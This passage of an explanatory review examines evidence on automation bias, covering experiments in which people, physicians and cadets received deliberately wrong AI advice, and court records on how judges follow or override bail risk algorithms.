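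The researchers varied whether the suggestion came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had completed "extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it, and whether the suggestion was correct. They also measured participants' AI background, a combination of how familiar they were with AI, what they knew about it and what experience they had. They then estimated how often people at different levels changed their answers after receiving an AI's suggestion:

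| Measure | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. On their account, complete beginners distrust AI, people with some background rely on it too much, and those with the most background know when to question it.

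The estimates don't show that people in the middle of the knowledge scale rely on AI too much, because they count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. In the practice rounds, people correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than guessing. At that accuracy, following a well-tested system's advice a quarter of the time may not be often enough. The top of the scale also represents very few people, since only 25 of 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

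The evidence that AI background helps people choose which advice to follow is stronger. Horowitz and Kahn looked at participants who had done poorly during practice and later changed their answers on an AI's suggestion. As AI background rose, the share of those changes that were correct increased from about 50% to nearly 70%. But the researchers did not assign AI background, so education or general ability could explain some of the difference.

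People changed their answers more often for an adviser labeled human than for one labeled AI when the adviser had been through extensive testing and training. They followed the AI more often only when the adviser was still in training, perhaps because they expected an unfinished program to be better than a novice analyst.

The role of trust is less clear. People with above-average trust in AI changed their answers more often if the AI had completed its testing, while less trusting people paid little attention to whether it had. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that trust increases reliance. Yet in their four statistical models of responses to AI advice, people who felt more positive about AI changed their answers slightly less often, and the relationship was significant at the 5% level in only one model. Confidence in one's own ability had a more consistent effect. Participants who got every practice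 aircraft wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got them all right.

### Military cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who are training to become Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's features for themselves, the cadets switched to an AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public.

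Those percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. When the researchers analysed only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for sex, age, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI, the estimated rate was 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%).

Cadets and the public seemed about equally likely to reject good advice, doing so in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice. But the number of trials they report is close to what we would expect if they counted every easier round with AI advice. If they did, a participant whose first answer was already correct would count as having "rejected" correct advice that agreed with it. The figures are therefore weak evidence about aversion to algorithms.

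The evidence that cadets resisted bad advice is more convincing, but the cause is uncertain. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and decision-making, so training is a plausible explanation. The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft compared with 52% for the public, so they could more easily see that the advice was wrong. Adjusting for performance in the five practice rounds partly accounts for this difference, but five rounds measure skill only roughly.

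More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than humans, while the public leaned towards agreeing. However, the two groups had almost the same average score for overall trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), and neither trust nor AI background predicted who followed wrong advice. The statistical model could detect only straight-line relationships, so it could have missed the rise and fall that Horowitz and Kahn found in the larger sample.

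The groups also differed in ways unrelated to military training. The cadets were 72% male and received a little course credit for taking part, while the public sample was 43% male and came from nine countries. The public sample answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap should not matter much because identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, but people's willingness to accept an AI's suggestion might well depend on it.

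Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show what caused the difference. They also could not measure omission errors, because participants never had to notice a problem that the AI had failed to report. In Skitka's experiment, no form of training reduced omission errors.

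## Trials in which doctors receive wrong AI advice

Doctors, like pilots, train for years to notice when something is wrong. They are easier to test than pilots because a researcher can give them a written case or a scan with a known answer and choose whether the AI's advice will be right. These trials leave little doubt that wrong advice makes doctors' decisions worse, but it is much harder to tell whether doctors follow the advice because it comes from a machine.

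### Random assignment to good or bad advice

An ordinary trial compares doctors who have an AI with doctors who don't. It can't measure automation bias, because the benefit of correct advice may hide the harm from wrong advice. Some researchers therefore randomly assign doctors to receive either correct or deliberately wrong advice on the same cases, then compare their diagnoses. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in skill, workload and attitudes to AI. Other researchers show every doctor a mixture of correct and wrong advice.

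Researchers used this method before chatbots, in experiments with earlier decision-support software that Goddard and colleagues reviewed in 2012 and Lyell and Coiera in 2017. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians in the studies Goddard's team covered gave up a correct answer for the software's wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases.

The effect can be much larger when doctors have first seen the system do well. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the product credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion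 was right and 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

### A chatbot with planted errors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from a chatbot's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), they report a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

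Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half of the physicians could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. The other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and all physicians could also use conventional medical resources. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

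Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave marks for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points.

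These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the 14-point gap across all six cases implies a gap of about 28 points in those three. If the errors also had no effect on physicians who never consulted ChatGPT, the gap among those who did was about 40 points. Both figures are rough because physicians chose whether to consult ChatGPT.

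The trial doesn't show that the physicians would have done better alone, because the comparison group also had ChatGPT's help. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026), the abstract of a talk, mistakenly describes the 14-point fall as relative to "unassisted physicians". Some of the gap is the benefit the comparison group got from correct advice. Suppose that on a typical flawed case a physician would have scored 75% alone, 85% with correct advice and 57% with wrong advice. The gap would be 28 points, of which 18 would be the harm from wrong advice and 10 the lost benefit of correct advice.

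Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a more basic objection, that any wrong information would have this effect. A physician who hears a confident but mistaken diagnosis from a respected colleague will probably do worse too, and nobody would call that automation bias. Qazi's team varied whether the advice was correct but not its source.

To answer the objection, researchers would need to give two more groups the same texts, correct and flawed, and attribute them to a human specialist. The part of the harm that is specific to machines would then be

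(score with correct AI advice − score with wrong AI advice) − (score with correct human advice − score with wrong human advice)

If wrong advice lowered physicians' scores by 14 points whether they believed it came from an AI or a specialist, the machine label would explain none of the harm. If it lowered them by 14 points from an AI and 5 from a specialist, the label would explain 9. Such a trial would have to be larger than Qazi's, because a difference between two differences is harder to measure than either one. With physicians as varied as Qazi's, the four groups would need about 176 people in total to match the precision of the original result. A fifth group with no advice would show how much of the harm came from the wrong advice itself and how much from missing the help of correct advice.

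AI advice may not be more persuasive than human advice. In the aircraft experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, people changed their answers more often in response to a fully trained human analyst than to a fully tested AI. This matters less for patient safety, because a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch an AI's errors has a problem even if those doctors would have believed the same advice from a colleague.

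### Wrong answers that look well supported

Language models can make a wrong answer convincing by supplying reasons and references. Chanda, Wies and colleagues studied this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). They used CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers with links to its sources. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone. Then they saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and either kept or changed their own answer.

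Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these, or 65%, but how they had judged the sources made a large difference:

| Situation | No source seemed to support CORA | At least one source seemed to support CORA |
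|---|---|---|
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |

A general belief that machines are rational can't easily explain this pattern. The same physicians used the same system throughout, and when the sources looked irrelevant, they rejected its wrong answers nearly every time. They seem to have weighed the evidence on the screen. That was usually sensible, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source, compared with 66% of the rest.

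However, Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supporting sources at random. A physician who was already coming round to CORA's answer might have judged an ambiguous source more generously, so being persuaded could have influenced the judgement of the source. The researchers told participants to judge the sources regardless of whether the answer was right, and repeated this above every rating, but people can't always follow such an instruction. The groups of 23 and 25 decisions are also small. A better test would attach relevant or irrelevant sources at random to the same wrong answers.

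### Averaging, anchoring and time pressure

People can also shift their estimates towards wrong advice without accepting it. This can happen through *anchoring*, in which a number people have seen pulls their later estimates towards it. Even an irrelevant number can have this effect, so anchoring does not require any belief about machines.

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, for automation bias and anchoring. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. This percentage matters because a genetic test can wrongly come back negative if the sample has too few tumour cells. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again, this time with predictions from a real AI model that was accurate on about half of them. For half of the images in each round, they had only ten seconds.

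The researchers counted automation bias when an expert's first estimate put the sample on the correct side of a 25% threshold, but the AI put it on the wrong side and the expert's second estimate did the same. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates (about 7%). In another 29, the AI's advice moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one. The experts' estimates were still closer to the truth on average with the AI than without it, so a hospital that looked only at average error would have missed that more threshold judgements got worse than better.

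To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues estimated how much each expert's final figure depended on the AI's prediction and how much on the expert's own earlier estimate. The weights were 0.44 for the AI and 0.55 for the expert. They count any systematic shift towards the AI as anchoring, which seems too broad, because it is reasonable to average one's own estimate with an equally good one. The better evidence for anchoring is that experts still shifted towards the AI's prediction when it was poor, though by less.

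Experts who average their own estimate with the AI's can be counted as showing automation bias. Suppose the true figure is 30%. An expert first estimates 32%, then sees an AI prediction of 12% and settles on the midpoint, 22%. She counts as a case because she has crossed the researchers' threshold, although she never accepted the AI's answer or stopped using her own judgement.

Some of the 38 cases may not be due to the AI. Experts often give a different estimate when they see the same image again, and no group in this experiment repeated the task without help. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* suggests how much this can matter. In that study, clinicians replaced 46 correct diagnoses with wrong ones after seeing an AI's suggestion. In 33 of those cases the AI had agreed with their original diagnosis, so they can't have been following it.

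The pathology experiment is more useful on time pressure, which the researchers varied themselves:

| Measure | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the expert's earlier estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's prediction | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |

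Under the ten-second limit, experts relied on the AI somewhat more and their worst mistakes were larger, but they did not make mistakes more often. Most of their reliance on the AI remained when they had no time limit. In a hospital, pressure comes from a queue of cases and builds up over a shift, so the effect there could be greater than in the test.

### Trust that outlasts the evidence

In two experiments published in 2026, physicians saw an AI fail. A doctor who believed too strongly in the AI might keep trusting it afterward.

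Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, recruited 241 physicians online for two experiments about an invented disease and analysed the answers of the 223 who passed the attention checks. Each physician saw 60 patients, one at a time. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well for both groups.

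In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100. The researchers used the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct answer.

| | Experiment 1: "high" | Experiment 1: "low" | Experiment 2: "high" | Experiment 2: "low" |
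|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Physicians' rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Right answer | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The physicians gave the drug more often to patients the AI had labelled as sensitive and ended up thinking it worked better for them. After 60 patients, those in the first experiment still rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. (The researchers did not ask this in the second.)

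The label partly created the evidence that seemed to confirm it. In the first experiment, a physician who treated patients at the average rates would have seen about 19 of the 30 "high" patients recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 "low" ones. The whole difference came from withholding a useful drug more often from the "low" patients. To discover the mistake, the physician had to compare the treated patients in one group with only the treated patients in the other. Something similar can happen in a hospital if staff give less care to patients whom a system has scored as unlikely to benefit.

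Belief in AI did not explain which physicians made the mistake. Those who thought the AI more reliable, or who had more positive attitudes to AI in general, did not follow its labels significantly more than others. Vinas and colleagues had found the same mistake the year before among members of the public, using labels that they did not describe as coming from an AI. Different people took part, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that an official-looking category is enough to cause the mistake.

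The researchers also concede that the deference may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and doctors are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These reasons justify their treatment decisions better than their final ratings, which they could have based on what they had just seen.

In the second study, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), participants could use skills they already had. Forty-eight participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but in the study it was right on 90% of the first ten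 recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. With only two possible answers, participants must have rejected the AI's answer in 58% of the final cases and shared its mistake in 42%. They would have made only some of these mistakes without the AI, because unaided accuracy stayed about level through the experiment and was higher than accuracy with the AI in each of the last three blocks. In the first block, participants with the AI did worse than the AI would have done alone.

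Only six of the 48 participants mentioned a decline in the AI's reliability without prompting, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes, even though the picture of the heart sound on the screen did not match the recording in the last block. Trust in the AI fell only slightly.

The figure of 96% may account for much of this. Take a physician who is right 80% of the time, and suppose that her errors are unrelated to the AI's. If she and the AI disagree, the chance that the AI is the one who is right is

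(0.96 × 0.20) / (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80)

or about 86%. She should give way. Her mistake is to keep using the 96% after the pattern of disagreement has changed. With an AI that accurate, she should disagree with it on about two recordings in ten. With one that is always wrong, she will disagree on about eight in ten. A physician who kept count would have known that something had gone wrong, although she might have wondered whether it was her own hearing.

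Some participants seem to have blamed themselves. Those who classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer became less confident in their first answers over the experiment, even though those answers did not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted their own judgement before they doubted the machine, but call this interpretation tentative and say it needs further testing.

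A belief clearly influenced the physicians here, but it was a belief in a specific figure that the researchers had supplied. A physician could believe that figure without thinking that machines in general are rational. None of these trials compared doctors who were told the system was impartial or logical with doctors who were told it was not, so for now the evidence that plausible content misleads doctors is considerably better than the evidence that faith in machines does.

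### Deciding before seeing the answer

Many researchers recommend making doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This should stop the AI's answer from shaping how they look at the case, and it gives them something to compare the answer with.

The heart-sound study tested this remedy by having half of the participants classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer, then letting them revise their classification. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, the size of that difference is uncertain, but there was no sign of the benefit the researchers had predicted.

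One possible reason is that answering before seeing the AI's advice makes disagreements more noticeable without showing who is wrong. If a participant believes the system is 96% accurate and it says "abnormal" after she has answered "normal" for the seventh time, she may conclude that she is bad at the task.

A study of skin disease diagnosis reached a more favourable conclusion, but on weaker evidence. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, later published in *Nature Medicine*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Some diagnosed each photograph before seeing the AI's suggestion, and others saw the suggestion first. The two groups were about equally accurate once both had seen the same information.

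Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that physicians decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, because more of the participants who saw it first were "deferential". A participant counted as deferential if every correct diagnosis came on a case where the AI was also correct. This is a poor measure for these physicians, whose first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without help. The AI was wrong on two or three of each physician's 12 cases. A physician who was right 11.5% of the time and ignored the AI completely would still have a 78% chance of getting two such cases wrong, and could then count as deferential.

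Deciding first may be worth its cost for another reason, which is that it makes doctors keep practising.

### Explanations, confidence signals and training

Xu's team mainly wanted to know whether explanations help people judge an AI's advice. Participants saw the AI's suggestion alone or with a heat map of the areas of the image that had influenced it, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from a language model. The study also included 623 members of the public, who had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles.

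Written explanations made the AI more persuasive to the public, whether or not it was right. Correct advice raised people's accuracy by 13.4 percentage points with a written explanation and 8.6 points without one. Wrong advice lowered it by 21.1 points with a written explanation and 14.6 points without one. By these figures, written explanations would improve accuracy overall if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time, and in the experiment it was right 83% of the time. But the explanations did this by making people agree with the AI more, which doesn't help an overseer recognize when it is wrong.

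The primary care physicians' accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong, whatever kind of explanation they saw. This may mean they resisted the wrong advice, but they were right only about one time in nine, so their accuracy could not fall much. The comparison with 320 medical students is more informative, because the students did the same task and relied on the AI more. With written explanations, the physicians were no more accurate than with the suggestion alone, but their confidence matched their accuracy better.

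Other results on explanations are mixed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 82.7% accuracy with explanations and 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone, though 20 of them did worse with the explanations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. A deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points even when it came with explanations. The explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

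The explanations in these experiments are written to support the AI's conclusion. When a diagnosis is wrong, the written explanation cites whatever features of the image fit it. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the AI mistook a harmless but unusual mole for melanoma and cited the mole's asymmetry, which sounded right to people without medical training.

Showing doctors how confident the AI is might work better, because it can give them reason to doubt the advice as well as to trust it. In March 2026, Qazi described an ongoing randomised trial with 72 physicians that tests a confidence signal as a "behavioral nudge" to correct their level of trust. Such a signal can help only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. In the heart-sound study, a number about the AI's reliability misled participants.

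Training and experience offer some protection, but nobody has shown how much. All the physicians in Qazi's chatbot trial had taken the 20-hour course, which did not make them immune to wrong advice. Because the trial had no untrained physicians, it cannot show whether they would have done worse. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports far less automation bias among more senior trainees in breast imaging, in a sample of only 20. Senior doctors may resist bad advice because they know more about the disease or because they are more confident in general, but confidence alone would also make them reject good advice.

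### When AI help improves care

The trials with planted errors give doctors wrong advice far more often than a working product would. If doctors lose about 28 points on each flawed case, a rough estimate from Qazi's trial, an AI that erred in 5% of cases would lower average scores by 1.4 points compared with one that never erred. An AI could easily make up for that loss by preventing other errors.

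In the ear study, the clinicians corrected 384 wrong diagnoses after seeing the AI's suggestions, more than eight times the number they changed from right to wrong. When the AI disagreed with them, they accepted its suggestion 79% of the time, and 96% of the resulting diagnoses were correct. When they rejected it, their final diagnosis was right only 32% of the time. Professors accepted the AI's suggestion less often than junior doctors, but most of their rejections were mistakes too.

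Studies of real patients also provide evidence of benefit. Knowable Magazine describes an analysis of 43 clinical trials in which AI-assisted colonoscopies revealed more polyps than conventional ones, though a separate colonoscopy study raises the question of how AI affects doctors' own skills. In a randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that specialists had copied a chatbot's assessments into their own work. A computer classifier could barely distinguish the notes of specialists whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other specialists. This suggests that specialists did not copy the assessments wholesale, but comparing notes in bulk could miss a few cases in which the chatbot misled someone.

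Doctors can also gain too little from a good system. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone did better than either group. The physicians with access had apparently ignored or failed to draw out much useful advice. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, pairing access with training may produce stronger results. That paper's own experiment with live suggestions during a consultation found both a benefit and signs of overreliance.

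### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Doctors who defer to a diagnosis on a screen may ignore most of the warnings from the same computer. Hospital software interrupts them with alerts about drug interactions, allergies and patients who may be deteriorating. Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals, says physicians routinely ignore 90% to 96% of alerts. The company repeats this figure from elsewhere and does not say which alerts it covers, so it is only a rough indication.

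Censinet presents the figure as evidence of growing distrust, but it can be sensible to ignore alerts from a system that has often been wrong. The company also describes a system that produced 109 alerts for every patient who needed treatment. If each alert took two minutes to check, a doctor would spend more than three and a half hours finding that one patient. But doctors who get used to ignoring alerts may also ignore the one that matters. This loss of attention is usually called *alert fatigue*, and it is what Parasuraman and Riley meant by disuse of automation after too many false alarms.

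Doctors seem to respond to what they have learned about each system and to how much work it gives them. If they obeyed computers because they thought computers were rational, they should obey the alerts as well. An alert interrupts a doctor who already has a plan, and acting on it means extra work, whereas accepting a suggested diagnosis saves work for a doctor who still needs one. Doctors also see the same false alarms every day, but may not discover for months, if ever, that a diagnosis they accepted was wrong.

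## Court records on how judges use algorithmic recommendations

Judges, like doctors, reject much of the advice they get from computers. Many courts record both what an algorithm recommended and what the judge decided, so researchers can study thousands of real decisions about people's liberty. But the records don't show what the judge thought of the algorithm. To work out why judges followed or ignored it, researchers look for situations in which one factor changed and the rest stayed the same.

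### A new recommendation for an old score

In June 2011, Kentucky's legislature added a recommendation against money bail for defendants with fewer than 14 risk points. Before and after the change, a court officer phoned a judge within 24 hours of the booking, and the judge decided within minutes. The judge could hear the defendant's risk level but not the number of points. Under the new law, a judge who disagreed had to give the officer a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

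Albright analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, when the points table did not change. The law recommended release without money bail in 90% of cases, but before it took effect judges had been granting this in only 32%. Afterwards, the rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. The rate did not rise similarly for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

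Albright compared people just below the high-risk cut-off with people just above it to isolate the recommendation's effect. A defendant with 13 points poses nearly the same risk as one with 14, but the recommendation covered only the defendant with 13. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often judges released the lower-scoring group without money bail. It also shows the corresponding difference at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where both groups had the same recommendation.

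| Boundary | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high risk (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low and moderate risk (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Judges already treated defendants on either side of the high-risk cut-off differently before the law, partly because they heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other. More of the defendants just above the cut-off also had felony convictions. The change of 6.2 percentage points excludes both influences, provided they stayed the same. It is large compared with the share of defendants with a risk score of 14 whom judges released without money bail, which was 16%.

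The law also required officers to report the risk level, which they had previously been free to leave out, so some judges may have been reacting to the level and not to the recommendation. Albright used the low-risk boundary to estimate how often this could have happened. The gap there before the law was about 80% of its later size (7.9 divided by 9.9), which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a 30% to 40% increase in lenient decisions near the cut-off.

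Those figures come from the latest version of the paper, dated April 2025. Albright put the increase near the cut-off at 50% in March 2024 and at 40% in another version. The 50% figure still circulates, and the latest version gives it as the unadjusted increase for all low- and moderate-risk defendants (15 points on a base of 31%).

### Sharing the blame

Albright's explanation for the new law's effect is that the recommendation shifted some of the blame for a lenient mistake from the judge to the legislature. If judges had followed the algorithm because they thought it was rational, the law should have made little difference, since the score was no more rational in July 2011 than in May.

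In Albright's model, a judge compares two risks. If the judge releases a defendant without money bail, there is a chance *m* that the defendant will miss court or get arrested again, which would cost the judge an amount *B* in blame. If the judge demands money, there is a chance *d* that the defendant will stay in jail, and the judge puts a cost *J* on that. The judge demands money when

*mB* > *dJ*

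For example, suppose *m* is 20%, *B* is 10, *d* is 50% and *J* is 2. The expected loss is 2 for release and 1 for demanding money, so the judge demands money. If the recommendation lowers *B* to 4, the expected loss for release falls to 0.8 and the judge releases the defendant, even though *m*, the judge's estimate of the risk, has not changed.

Judges hardly needed an algorithm to see that people arrested for misdemeanours who had none of the listed risk factors were low risk, so the new law gave judges almost no new information about them. Their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

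This is good evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges, but it is weaker evidence about blame, which Albright did not measure. Some judges may have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes. Disagreeing also took slightly more effort, because judges had to give a reason, even if it was only two words long. Albright cites a report that New York City judges routinely announced in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, which suggests that judges care who gets blamed. None of these explanations requires judges to have faith in machines.

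Even after the increase, judges released only about 46% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, although the law recommended it for all of them. According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), reforms based on risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. Releases without money bail can increase without much change in Kentucky's jail population because defendants who can afford bail go home either way.

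### When judges overrule the algorithm

Frequent disagreement would be reassuring if judges disagreed in the right cases. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether they did, using 37,855 bail cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The 62 judges received a report on each defendant with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. They usually decided based on the report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes.

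The judges paid some attention to the algorithm. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where its recommendation switched from release to detention. But they detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing, and 54% of the people it recommended detaining got out. (Some of the releases depended on the defendant paying bail, so they were not entirely the judge's choice.)

It is hard to tell whether these overrides were mistakes, because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues relied on the court's shift system, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random. The most lenient judges released nearly everyone, so the misconduct rate among the people they released was close to what it would have been if everyone had been released. The researchers extrapolated from the pattern across judges to estimate that rate, and did the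 same for people below each risk score. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that strict judges would not look more accurate just because they released fewer people.

After allowing for chance variation, an estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% did worse than a rule that released the same number of people at random, though that figure is quite uncertain (standard error of 14 points). On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points.

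The break-even formula helps explain why overriding the algorithm successfully is so difficult. An estimated 13.8% of the people the algorithm recommended releasing would have missed court or been rearrested, so the recommendation was right for the other 86.2%. If both kinds of mistake count equally, a judge who detains people against this advice will make fewer mistakes than the algorithm only if they are more than six times as likely to detain someone who would misbehave as someone who would not (0.862 divided by 0.138 is about 6.2).

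The formula is less useful for the recommendations to detain. The estimates imply that only about 19% of those defendants would have misbehaved, so counting both mistakes equally would favour releasing nearly everyone. Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate avoids this problem. A judge who overrides the algorithm once to jail someone and once to free someone leaves the release rate unchanged, and reduces misconduct only if the jailed person was the riskier of the two. If the judge chose at random from each group, the freed person would have a 19% chance of misconduct and the jailed person a 14% chance. To match the algorithm, the judge needs information that makes up those five percentage points.

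The algorithm was only slightly better than chance at choosing whom to release. Releasing everybody would have led to misconduct in an estimated 14.7% of cases, less than a percentage point more than releasing only the people it recommended. The judges chose worse than chance. Among the people who actually went free, the rate was 15.9%, which is 1.2 points higher than if everybody had been released and a larger difference than the algorithm's improvement.

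Some of the judges' errors have plausible causes. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which do little to predict whether someone will misbehave. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for serious violence while on release, they detained more low-risk people. They also relied more on money bail, which tends to free whoever can pay.

The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, but they seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, these judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. Years of experience did not distinguish the two groups, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the more accurate judges.

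These results depend on estimates of how people whom judges never released would have behaved, but the researchers got similar results with other methods. When they used only the most lenient judge at each score and assumed the best case for the judges, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Because judges may care more about violence than about missed court dates, the researchers also weighted each offence by its cost to society, and the share was 91%.

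Most of these judges would have made more accurate decisions by deferring to the algorithm more often. Psychologists who compared experts with formulas made the same complaint long ago, whereas the worry about automation bias is that people defer too much. Oversight can still be useful, since a few judges clearly improved on the algorithm's recommendations, but a high override rate is poor evidence that a court is checking its algorithm well.

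### Little change in a randomised trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports early results from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge received advice from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on age and criminal history. The judge received the scores and a recommendation only if the case number was even. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and could hear from the lawyers.

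| Judge's decision | Without the assessment (943 cases) | With the assessment (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Release on a signed promise to return | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bond of up to $1,000 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Larger cash bond | 11.2% | 11.9% |

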